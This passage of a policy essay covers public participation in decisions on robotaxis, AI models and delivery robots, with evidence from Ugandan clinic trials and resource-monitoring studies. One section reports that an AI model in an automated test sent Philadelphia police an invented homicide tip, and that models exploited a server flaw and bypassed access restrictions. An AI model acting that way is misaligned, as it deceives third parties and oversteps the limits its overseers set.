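Bystanders can help by supplying evidence of this kind. No one can say how much the video influenced the DMV, but a dated recording gives officials something to check, as the aerial photographs of xAI's turbines did in Memphis. San Francisco had collected hundreds of reports by 2023 and submitted them to the CPUC, which left road safety to the DMV. A group that records incidents should therefore report every incident to the DMV, and copy in the CPUC only when passengers are involved.

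The drawback of relying on incidents is that somebody has to be in danger before the regulator acts. In Cruise's case, the regulator acted after a woman ended up under the car.

Legislation takes longer, but it can change the rules for every company. Until recently, police in California could not ticket a car with no driver. In September 2025, for example, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket. A 2024 state law, written by a legislator who represented San Francisco, set out how police should report such violations from July 2026. It also required companies to respond when emergency officials order their cars out of an area.

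The DMV built both ideas into the rules it adopted in spring 2026. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid an emergency zone. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* states that a company whose cars ignore the order risks having its permit restricted or suspended. According to Sierra Daily News, the DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions, so it has options short of the total suspension it imposed on Cruise. November's freeway ban was one such limit.

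The emergency zones respond fairly directly to the San Francisco fire department's complaint. The 55 incidents did not change the vote in August 2023, but they very likely helped to produce a rule through the legislature nearly three years later. Probably the best reason to turn up at a hearing that is already lost is that the record of incidents can be useful to someone with more power than the officials who heard it.

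A newer law gives local governments some enforcement power. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) explains that Senate Bill 1246 allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. The bill also requires companies to provide stronger operator support from 2028. Thirty minutes is a long delay in an emergency, and $10,000 is a small fine for a company like Waymo.

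San Francisco's lawsuit had no visible effect, and MTS's protest changed at most one question that staff put to Waymo. Written comments in the rulemaking had more effect, especially when they came from organisations that had lawyers and made specific requests, such as those about the airports.

Murga (2026) reports in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that local transport officials renewed their call for control over how driverless cars operate in November 2026, after the freeway ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station. MTS had asked for much the same in February, when it warned about its trolleys. Under the new laws, San Diego may be able to fine a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for long enough, but the city still has no say in whether the service operates there.

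## General-purpose models and AI agents, which no public body approves

San Diego's transit agency had no veto over robotaxis, but it knew which agencies were deciding and could write to them. Usually no agency decides whether a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can be released. The developer tests the model, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and releases it. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models before release but can't block them. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks and to notify the European Commission, but they don't need its permission. China comes closest to an approval process, since companies have to register public chatbots with the internet regulator before launch. The regulator's review focuses on content, especially political content, and the people affected have no part in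 it.

### Why the three models have little to attach to

The three models have the same problems here as with CV-screening software. There is no permit application, no community that can decide together, and no regulator whose permission the developer needs to change its product. An AI agent can also fill in a form on a website in any country, so a map of the people it might affect would have to cover the world.

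A model may also pose a small risk of a very large harm. Several developers have warned that future models might help someone make a biological weapon, or might escape human control. If releasing a model carried a one in ten thousand chance of a disaster that kills a million people, it would cause a hundred deaths on average, enough to justify a hearing in almost any other industry. But each of the world's eight billion people would have only a 1 in 80 million chance of dying. Few of them would spend an evening at a hearing about a risk that small, and a US federal court would probably not find the injury imminent enough to give them standing to sue.

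The one-in-ten-thousand figure would also be a guess, because developers hold most of the evidence about their models, and experts who have seen some of it still disagree. Anyone can check New Jersey's stressor count against a public map. Waiting for an incident, as California's regulators largely did with robotaxis, is a much worse plan if the first serious incident could be the disaster.

### A false tip about a murder

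Smaller incidents have already affected outsiders. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the US company Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up tasks and carried them out on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade the model to log in, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. The model wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

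Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the tip was submitted. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until then. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached investigators. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

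The public found out from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), two days after the police. In other cases, Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It described the real-world impact as minimal.

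That seems fair for the false tip, but only because the tip ended up as spam. A more convincing one could have sent detectives after an innocent person or given the victim's family false hope. Those people would have been bystanders too, and a notice to the police would have reached them only if the police passed it on.

An AI agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Police officials met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), but by then the company had already found the problem itself. It has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and it is changing its training. Outsiders could hardly have found the problem. The police had the tip in their records for 81 days, with no way of knowing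 that an AI had written it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the scale of an earlier search, for models that had reached the open internet by mistake during security tests.

A rule that agents must identify themselves when they submit a form would therefore probably have helped the police more than a right to comment on the model's release. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the case, and companies would disclose fewer cases if legislatures heavily punished every disclosure. But the police shouldn't have to depend on a company choosing to tell them.

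### What outsiders have now

The main US arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

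The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to several. By 31 December each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. The controls are meant partly to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic's October cases fit that description fairly well. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or gives outsiders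 a way to ask the auditor questions.

Since January 2026, California law has required developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to warn the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Individual reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. New York has a similar law with a 72-hour deadline, due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

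In California, an incident generally counts only if someone dies or is injured, a catastrophe happens, or a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe much more likely. The Philadelphia tip would almost certainly not have qualified.

In the EU, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The AI Act gives businesses that build on a model an explicit right to complain to the AI Office about its developer, but gives members of the public only a general right to complain to a national authority. A family that received a false message from an agent might know about it before the developer, which can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

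The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand documents that no bystander could get. It confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly asking about safety incidents and safeguards. The inquiry had begun in the summer, before Anthropic told anybody in Philadelphia about the tip. The FTC can act against a practice as unfair if the practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. This test suits bystanders fairly well, because they usually can't avoid the harm. In 2023, the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after its system wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves.

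| Arrangement | Can an affected person start it? | Can they see the result? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Only what the companies or the White House choose to publish |
| California's incident reports | Yes, but the office need not review the report | A yearly anonymised summary |
| EU incident reports | No, though they can complain to a national authority | Generally not |
| FTC inquiry | They can complain, but the FTC decides whether to investigate | If it leads to a lawsuit or settlement; the public usually has 30 days to comment on a proposed settlement |

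### When developers asked the public

Some developers have also asked the public how their models should behave. In the best-documented exercise, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population, help draw up rules for a chatbot. On a website called Polis, participants voted on rules that other people had proposed and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

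Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike, and here it found two. It then estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares. A statement supported by 80% of one group and 70% of the other scores 0.56, while one supported by 95% of one group but only 20% of the other scores 0.19, even if most people like it overall. The organisers kept the high-scoring statements, merged duplicates and rewrote them as instructions for choosing the better of two answers. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's list, or "constitution", and another on its own constitution.

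The two lists overlapped by about half. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. People who tried both models found them about equally helpful and harmless, and the public's model showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes. Both were research models, but the exercise did lead to a small change in a product. Anthropic took a principle on respect for disability rights from the public's list and added it to the constitution for Claude 3, which it released in March 2024. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document that its staff wrote after feedback from outside experts.

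OpenAI's exercise, also from 2023, was a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied, and ten received $100,000 each to test ways of gathering public views. OpenAI said from the start that it did not intend the results to be binding. It announced a team to build on the work in January 2024, but it is hard to trace any of the ten projects to a particular change in a released model.

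A later survey had a clearer effect. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to compare possible answers from a chatbot, and checked their preferences against its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It then changed some passages. It rejected other suggestions, including one to allow political messages tailored to particular groups, which it said risked mass manipulation. OpenAI was probably right about that, and it at least gave a reason. But the company chose the question and the participants, and decided which suggestions to accept, so the exercise counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

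These exercises were mostly about how a chatbot should talk to its users. A representative sample includes people who don't use the product, but that doesn't help them much if the questions aren't about them. Nobody asked participants whether a company should release a model at all, or let it act on other people's websites.

### A public limit on risk

Some proposals would give the public a say on those larger questions. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely, and "strong public buy-in". The statement does not define public buy-in or specify which country's public would have to give it.

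The public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor planned for the English coast, is a more practical precedent. It sat for 340 days between 1983 and 1985 while objectors questioned the industry's experts. The inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended approval. He also recommended that the safety regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, so that the public could debate them. The regulator did so in 1988, suggesting that nobody living near a large industrial plant should face a yearly risk of death from it above 1 in 10,000, and that most people would accept a yearly risk of 1 in a million.

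Those figures would be far too lax for a risk that everyone bears. If all eight billion people faced a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, an average of 800,000 would die each year, and even 1 in a million would mean 8,000 deaths. A limit for AI models would therefore have to cover the total expected harm as well as the risk to each person.

A randomly selected citizens' assembly could propose such a limit after hearing from experts. Belgium ran a panel of this type on AI in 2024, with 60 people meeting over three weekends, though it dealt with AI in general and could only give advice. A legislature could instead set up a licensing agency, as some AI researchers proposed in 2023, and let outside groups join its cases as parties. Licensing would help bystanders more, because the agency would have to make and defend a public decision about each model. A country could also use both, with the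 assembly proposing the limit and the agency applying it.

### Objections to a public say

Most people can't judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, so it makes sense to leave that estimate to specialists. But specialists have no special authority on how much risk other people should bear, so the public could set that limit. If one expert puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, though, the choice of expert matters more than the limit. The public's limit would need a rule for disagreements, such as using the more cautious of the credible estimates.

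Speed is a problem if the public has to consider each model separately. Sizewell B took more than four years from the start of the inquiry to approval, while AI companies release new models every few months. A general limit would avoid this, because the public could set it once and revise it occasionally. Consultation can also be much quicker than an inquiry. One of OpenAI's grant teams developed a process that took two weeks, cost about $10,000, involved more than 1,500 people and produced guidelines with at least 75% support. But participants considered questions like how a chatbot should give medical advice, which are much easier than how much risk of catastrophe to accept.

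The strongest objection to letting one country's public refuse a model is competition between countries. If American voters blocked a release, a company elsewhere might soon offer something similar. Americans would still be exposed to it, and they would have given up the benefits and some influence over how the technology develops. The objection is much weaker against smaller duties, such as making agents identify themselves or telling people promptly when a model has acted on their systems. These duties would cost a developer little and would hardly help its rivals.

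Finally, critics can argue that the public should have its say through elected governments, because a sample of 1,000 people has no mandate and can't be voted out. American voters elected the administration that signed the accord, so the accord arguably reflects a public say, although probably few people voted on this issue. But someone in Brazil or Nigeria may face the same risk and has no vote in US elections. Dahl's friend raised this problem half seriously in 1970. The argument for elected governments also doesn't justify leaving the decision to developers. Elected legislatures created the utility commissions and gave outsiders the right to take part in their cases, and they could do the same for AI models.

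## Finding out whether participation changed anything

A legislature deciding whether to let outsiders join cases about AI models would want to know whether such rights have changed decisions elsewhere. That is hard to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened without those rights.

Suppose an agency decides 100 permit applications in a year. Residents contest 30 of them, so the agency holds hearings on those and refuses 6. It holds no hearings on the other 70 and refuses 2. A campaigner could truthfully report that the agency refused 20% of the applications that had a hearing and 3% of those that didn't. The campaigner might conclude that hearings make a refusal seven times as likely.

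But residents tend to contest the worst projects. Suppose 32 of the 100 projects are large polluters, and the agency refuses a quarter of those whether or not anybody objects. Residents contest 24 of the large polluters, and the agency refuses 6 of those and 2 of the other 8. It approves all 68 smaller projects, including 6 that had hearings. These are exactly the campaigner's figures, even though the hearings changed nothing.

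The same figures could also hide a real effect. A project withdrawn before the decision, as Google's was in Indianapolis, isn't counted as a refusal. The agency may also have learned from earlier hearings to turn down certain projects without prompting, and those refusals would be counted among the cases without a hearing.

People also choose which decisions to fight. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*, on public pressure campaigns aimed at US agencies, suggests that organisers may decide whether to run a campaign based on how likely they think it is to succeed. If they mostly fight cases they can win, a simple comparison of decisions with and without campaigns overstates the campaigns' effect. The same comparison understates it if organisers call on the public only when private lobbying has failed.

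### Fairer comparisons

The cleanest solution is a lottery to decide which permits get a hearing, so that the two groups differ only by chance. But if hearings raised the refusal rate from 3% to 10%, the agency would need about 190 permits in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take nearly four years at 100 permits a year. The lottery would also be unfair to neighbours who lost it. The agency could avoid this by giving everyone a hearing and using the lottery to decide which groups of neighbours also get a paid engineer.

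Researchers can use a strict cutoff somewhat like a lottery, by comparing places just above and just below it. In New Jersey, a block group where 41% of residents identify as minority gets an environmental justice review, while one with 39% usually doesn't. Such places are probably similar in other ways, so a consistent gap in their permit conditions would be good evidence that the review affects them. Without a lottery or a cutoff, researchers can compare states before and after a change in the law, as Fremeth and colleagues did with consumer advocates.

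None of this helps with a single decision, but an organiser can ask the developer or agency to write down its plan before the hearing. Any difference between that plan and the final decision at least needs an explanation. A developer who expects this may start with an inflated plan, much as electricity companies ask for higher rates than they expect to get. Evidence that participation changed the decision is more convincing when the decision relies on something only the participants supplied, such as the Illinois consumer group's valuation method or the door-to-door count in Union Hill.

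### What to count

The table ranks six measures, from the weakest evidence of influence to the strongest.

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | People knew about the meeting and could get there | The decision may already be final, as it was at the Savannah town hall |
| A reply | Somebody read the comment | An agency can answer every comment and change nothing |
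| Altered text | The document is different | The new passage may only defend the original decision |
| A permit condition | The project has a binding limit | The applicant may have planned to meet it anyway, as xAI probably did in Memphis |
| A refusal | The project can't go ahead on that site | The project may have been failing already, or may move next door |
| Less harm | People are better off | The harm may have moved, or fallen for another reason |

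The order isn't strict, because a condition that removes most of a plant's pollution may do more good than a refusal that sends the plant to a poorer town.

Attendance, replies and altered text are the easiest things to mistake for influence. In the *Conclusion* to the same work, Judge-Lord found that agencies responded to commenters who raised environmental justice, but were also more likely to discuss it when they simply received many comments. Judge-Lord suggests this may be because courts more often uphold policies that many people took part in. If so, agencies may discuss the issue partly to persuade a future judge.

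### What a vote changed in Indonesia

Satisfaction is missing from the table because people can become much happier with a process even when its decisions barely change. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose local projects, such as roads or water supplies, either at a meeting of representatives or by a vote of the villagers. About 80% of villagers took part in the votes, roughly twenty times the usual turnout at meetings.

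People in villages that voted were far more satisfied, knew more about the projects, expected to benefit more from them and were more willing to contribute. Olken found much smaller effects on which projects the villages chose, though he found some evidence that the projects women chose were in poorer areas when villages voted.

This could mean that voting makes people feel better without giving them more influence. But the representatives may already have been choosing what most villagers wanted, in which case voting would change little. The experiment also compared two kinds of participation, so it can't show what would have happened with none. Either way, if residents say in a survey that they liked a consultation about a data centre, that isn't evidence that the consultation changed the data centre.

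### Report cards for Ugandan clinics

*Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) provides the most striking evidence that participation can reduce harm. The trial covered 50 rural clinics in Uganda, where about half the staff were absent on a typical day. At 25 randomly chosen clinics, local organisations held one meeting for residents, another for staff, and a joint one where the two groups wrote an action plan. The organisations also handed out report cards comparing each clinic with others and with national standards.

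J-PAL's *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports that staff absence fell by 13 percentage points, from 47%. Deaths of under-fives were 97 per 1,000 births around these clinics, compared with 144 around the others, a reduction of a third. Four years later the death rate was still 23% lower. The programme cost about $10,000 per clinic, mostly to collect data for the report cards.

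The researchers then tried the meetings without the report cards at about half of another 25 clinics, and little changed. Communities with report cards had mostly picked problems that staff or patients could fix themselves, such as absence and opening hours, while those without them mostly asked for things that depended on others, such as more money or more reliable deliveries of medicine. This difference is a persuasive explanation for the weaker result, though a trial with about a dozen clinics on each side could easily miss a moderate effect.

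A larger trial, which began in 2014, copied the original as closely as possible but, unlike the original, found no fall in child deaths. *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) reports the results for 187 Ugandan clinics and 7,288 households. After 20 months, the quality of care had improved by 0.07 standard deviations and patient satisfaction by 0.08, both well below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call a weak effect. Clinics in the programme were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of key medicines, but residents did not monitor staff more closely or use the clinics more.

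Raffler and colleagues doubt that the meetings were too small to matter. Fewer than 20% of households in the villages had heard of them, but about 100 people came to the average community meeting, which they think should have been enough to put pressure on a handful of staff. The researchers put more weight on patients having no way to punish a bad clinic. Government health officials did have that power, and where they came to the meetings, the effect on the quality of care nearly doubled. Officials were not assigned to meetings at random, so those clinics may have differed in other ways.

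Conditions had also improved in the ten years between the trials. Raffler and colleagues compare six trials of very similar programmes, listed here by the national death rate when each began (for Uttar Pradesh, the state rate).

| Trial | Under-five deaths per 1,000 births | Did citizens apply more pressure? | Did clinic use rise? | Did child deaths fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No | Not reported |
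| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No | Not reported |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No | No |
| Uttar Pradesh, India, 2016 | 78 | Not reported | Yes | Reported both ways |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes | Yes |

For Uttar Pradesh, Raffler and colleagues describe a fall in child deaths in their text but no significant effect in their table. The overall pattern is still fairly clear, and it also appears within their own trial. Child deaths fell around the clinics that had recorded any at the start. More than half of the clinics had recorded none, so their figure could not have fallen.

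Only the 2004 Ugandan trial, which made the idea famous, found that citizens applied more pressure. In Sierra Leone, deaths fell without an increase in pressure, probably because more people went to the clinics. A meeting can therefore help people without giving them influence, by telling them that a service exists. This wouldn't help bystanders much, because they don't use the system that affects them.

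### Watching over water and forests

Trials involving shared natural resources are closer to a bystander's situation, because one person's pumping or logging affects everybody else. Purohit's *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts* summarises coordinated trials in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. Researchers introduced monitoring in 400 randomly chosen communities and compared them with 347 others. The programmes trained and paid local people to check wells, rivers or forests for at least a year, and sent the findings to residents and usually to whoever managed the resource.

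On average, monitoring modestly reduced the damage, measured physically as, for example, water pollution or forest loss. It helped most where the problem was worst. Residents also became more satisfied and knew more about the resource. Their willingness to help protect it rose in Liberia but fell in Peru, the one country where outsiders were the main threat to the forest.

Five of the six programmes got at least 80% of their communities to keep monitoring throughout the year, but few communities in Brazil did. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* links this to physical obstacles and to the difficulty of coordinating leaders and residents. Some instruments did not work in every village, and the organisations in charge had a weaker local presence.

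In Uganda, monitoring had no effect on the main measure of forest use, and forest loss rose in unmonitored areas nearby. The researchers tentatively concluded that some villagers had moved their cutting there to avoid punishment. Anyone measuring whether a refusal reduced harm should therefore also check neighbouring areas, such as the next town along the same power line if a town blocks a data centre.

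### When monitoring works

The trials suggest several conditions for success. Only one of these, the use of report cards, had a trial of its own, and that trial was small. The evidence for the others comes from comparing places that also differed in other ways.

Serious problems leave the most room for improvement. A city where driverless cars regularly block fire engines is more likely to benefit from residents' records than one where this has happened once.

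People also need specific local facts about something the recipient of their complaint can fix. Nobody can act directly on the complaint that "robotaxis are dangerous", but if a log shows that the cars stop outside one fire station every Friday evening, the operator knows which street to avoid.

The facts have to reach someone with the power to punish. In Uganda, health officials had that power, but patients didn't. San Francisco kept excellent records in 2023 but sent them to the wrong agency.

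Monitoring also has to be practical for the people doing it. Monitors in the six countries got training, payment and a regular schedule. Bystanders to an AI system usually have none of these, and they may not be able to see what they are meant to monitor. For example, a family can't tell from its own letters whether a welfare office's software makes more mistakes about similar families, so the office would have to publish error rates.

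Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial on the approval of an AI system. The clinic trials also involved patients, who are users rather than bystanders. Their results are a reasonable guide to what might help bystanders, but they don't justify promising a city that monitoring by residents will cut robotaxi incidents by any particular amount.

### Whose comments move a rule

There are no randomised trials of this kind for comments on US federal rules, so researchers compare what people asked for with what agencies did. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in the *Journal of Politics*, studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules but other commenters did not. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

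There are innocent explanations for some of this. A company may point out that a deadline is physically impossible, and a sensible agency would change it. Or an agency's draft may already have pleased environmental groups, leaving them little to ask for. But *Inequality in Administrative Democracy*, a later study with far more data, found a similar pattern. It covers more than 260,000 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law on financial regulation. Wealthier organisations were more likely to take part and had more success in shifting the rules.

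Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker, in *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), used a language model to read 65,000 letters about 417 rules that the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), proposed between 1995 and 2024. Companies' views matched the SEC's first draft 64% of the time, while those of retail investors (ordinary people who own shares) matched it 39% of the time. The letters can't have caused this gap, because commenters write after the draft appears. Earlier meetings may partly explain it, since 15% of companies' responses came with a meeting with officials, compared with about 1% of retail investors' responses.

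Retail investors' views were more likely to match the outcome when the SEC dropped part of a proposal. The researchers suggest that because rewriting a provision is legally risky, the SEC may find it easier to abandon one that meets strong resistance. They measured agreement, not whether investors' views caused the outcome. Still, the finding resembles what has happened with data centres, where residents have blocked many projects but seldom written the terms of those that went ahead.

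The SEC also cited academics, auditors and lawyers far more often than their effect on the rules would predict. If an agency quotes a bystander group's letter in a final decision, the group should therefore check whether the quotation supports what the agency had already planned to do.

### A ledger of who changed what

Most consultations keep such poor records that nobody could check whether participation changed anything. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "participation ledger", a database that links each contribution to what the developers did about it. In the paper's main example, residents at a planning workshop notice that an AI image generator draws a waterfront without a continuous path for wheelchairs.

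1. A facilitator records the complaint, along with what the residents consented to, how much they were paid and how others may use it.
2. The developers change the system's instructions and cite the complaint as the reason.
3. They add a test, which consists of a fixed set of prompts and the residents' own rules for scoring the pictures.
4. Every new version of the system has to take the test.
5. If a later version fails, a community representative can issue a "capability voucher", which pauses the image generator until the developers fix it.
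6. The people behind the test receive credit, which the organisation can convert into payment.

Mushkani looked for this kind of information in the public documents of four urban AI projects and found large gaps. Three adequately explained how they had recruited people, but only one gave the terms of payment, and none fully linked participants' contributions to particular changes. Mushkani worked on at least three of the four, so these projects took participation seriously, and the documents for an ordinary public purchase would probably have larger gaps.

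An organisation could still keep a perfect ledger when participation had changed nothing. Mushkani acknowledges that the link between a complaint and a change is only the developers' claim. Suppose a company had already decided to lower its robotaxis' speed near schools. It could wait for a parent to ask for this, make the change and cite the request as the reason. The ledger's security features would reveal later edits to the entry, but not whether it was true when written.

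The company could also leave out contributions that it would rather not answer. A request for ramps can easily be turned into a change and a test, but an objection to the whole system, like the one families raised in Allegheny County, can't. Mushkani warns of "performative compliance", in which organisations fill in the fields without giving up any power, and recommends independent oversight. Community representatives could also sign each entry with the developers, although this helps only if the organisation didn't pick the representatives.

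Two additions would make the ledger harder to fake. The organisation could record its plans before each consultation, so that readers can see which changes it had already intended to make. It could also be required to record a result for every contribution, including "rejected", and give a reason. Anyone could then count the objections that led to no change.

The tests are probably the best part of the proposal. San Francisco's complaints about fire engines could become a standard set of emergency scenes that every new version of a robotaxi's software has to handle. Passing would show that the software had really improved, though it would not prove that the city's complaints were the cause. Outsiders with access to the software could repeat the test, and the tests would still be available after the officials who attended the original hearing had left.

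Nobody has yet reported using the full ledger in a working public service. A record of who objected to a police system could endanger the people listed in it, so Mushkani allows false names and restricted access. The vouchers work only if the organisation has agreed to act on them. After a ledger has been running for a few years, a sceptic could check whether any voucher has paused something the organisation wanted to keep running.

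## Designing a process for one deployment

Suppose a company asks a city of 400,000 people for permission to run 200 delivery robots on its sidewalks. The robots are ordinary ones, boxes on wheels about the size of a picnic cooler that carry restaurant orders at up to 5 miles an hour. Chicago, with nearly seven times as many people, had about 100 such robots in early 2026, according to Hoodline's *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026). The hypothetical city would have about thirteen times as many robots per resident as Chicago.

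Customers in Chicago can opt out of robot delivery in the app they use to order food, but someone in a wheelchair who meets a robot on a narrow sidewalk has no such option.

### Deciding before the robots arrive

No law in Glendale, California, regulated or prohibited delivery robots when they appeared on its streets, Restaurant Business reported. When the mayor later called a moratorium a "knee-jerk reaction", he mentioned that restaurants liked the robots. In San José, two companies were already running 35 robots when officials presented draft rules to residents, according to San José Spotlight's *San Jose to develop regulations for delivery robots*.

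Chicago was right to propose its delivery robot pilot before the robots arrived, but they still surprised people. City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022) dates the proposal to July 2022. The first robots started work in December 2024, and a petition to pause them was circulating a year later, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). Few residents could have had a view on the robots in 2022, because they had never encountered one.

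The invented city therefore starts by passing a short ordinance that bans delivery robots without a permit. Its lawyers first check that state law allows this, since some states limit what cities may do. The city then considers whether to permit 50 robots in two neighbourhoods for six months, and leaves the other 150 for a separate decision once people have lived with the first ones. A more cautious option is San Francisco's testing permit, which San Francisco Public Works limits to 180 days, three robots per company and nine in total. Nine robots would probably bother few people, but the city would learn very little from them about the effects of 200.

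### Who is exposed and who speaks for them

Nearly everyone who walks in the two neighbourhoods will meet a robot, and most will step around it. A stalled robot is a much bigger problem for a wheelchair user who can't get down the kerb or a blind person who doesn't know it is there. People at bus stops also have a stake. Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago* reports that robots from two companies smashed two shelters within a week in March 2026. Delivery workers may lose income even if they never meet a robot.

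The city could hold an open hearing, consult disability organisations, or draw a panel of residents by lottery. A hearing would probably attract much the same kind of older, settled residents who attended the Boston housing meetings. Disability organisations know the subject best but can't speak for everyone else. A panel is more representative of the city's residents, but it can easily miss the people with the most at stake.

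If 5% of residents use a wheelchair, a walker or a white cane, a panel of 24 residents drawn at random has a 29% chance (0.95^24) of including none of them.

| Panel size | Chance of missing a group that is 5% of the city | Chance of missing a group that is 1% of the city |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 29% | 79% |
| 60 | 5% | 55% |
| 300 | Practically zero | 5% |

Wheelchair users alone might be nearer 1%, and a panel large enough to include them reliably would be too large for a discussion. Reserved seats solve this problem with almost no drawbacks. The city should reserve at least two seats for each group, because one person tends to become the spokesperson for everybody with a disability.

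The city draws 18 members from the whole population and reserves six seats, two each for wheelchair users, blind or partially sighted people, and delivery workers. It also fills the reserved seats by lottery from volunteers, so that neither the company nor the city can pick a friendly advocate.

This gives three small groups a quarter of the votes. The justification for disabled people's seats is that they have more at stake. The case for delivery workers is weaker, because they would lose out to a competitor but face no special danger on the sidewalk. A city could reasonably hear them as witnesses instead. The panel's report should show separately how the 18 and the six voted, so that anyone can see whether the reserved seats decided the result.

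### Money and evidence

Los Angeles requires each robot company to submit an outreach plan for older and disabled people, under LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021). This costs the city little, but it lets the company choose whom to talk to and what to ask. The invented city runs the panel itself over four Saturdays and pays members $200 a day plus transport. The panel chooses an access specialist and a robotics engineer to advise it.

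The company pays for all this through its application fee, which it owes whether or not the deployment is approved. Participants receive the money before the decision because paying them afterward, as happens in many utility cases, shuts out anyone who can't afford to wait.

The panel shouldn't rely only on the company's safety record. According to Government Technology, the two Chicago companies reported only a handful of incidents in 2025, over nearly 30,000 miles. Josh Robertson, who started the Chicago petition, said his online form collected around 850 reports of collisions, injuries and blocked sidewalks. People who visit a petition against robots aren't a neutral sample, and nobody seems to have checked the reports, but the companies have an equally obvious reason to count as few incidents as possible. Accounts of a single incident can also conflict. One resident said he tripped over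 a robot and needed stitches, while the company said he walked away without visible marks, though it later processed a claim.

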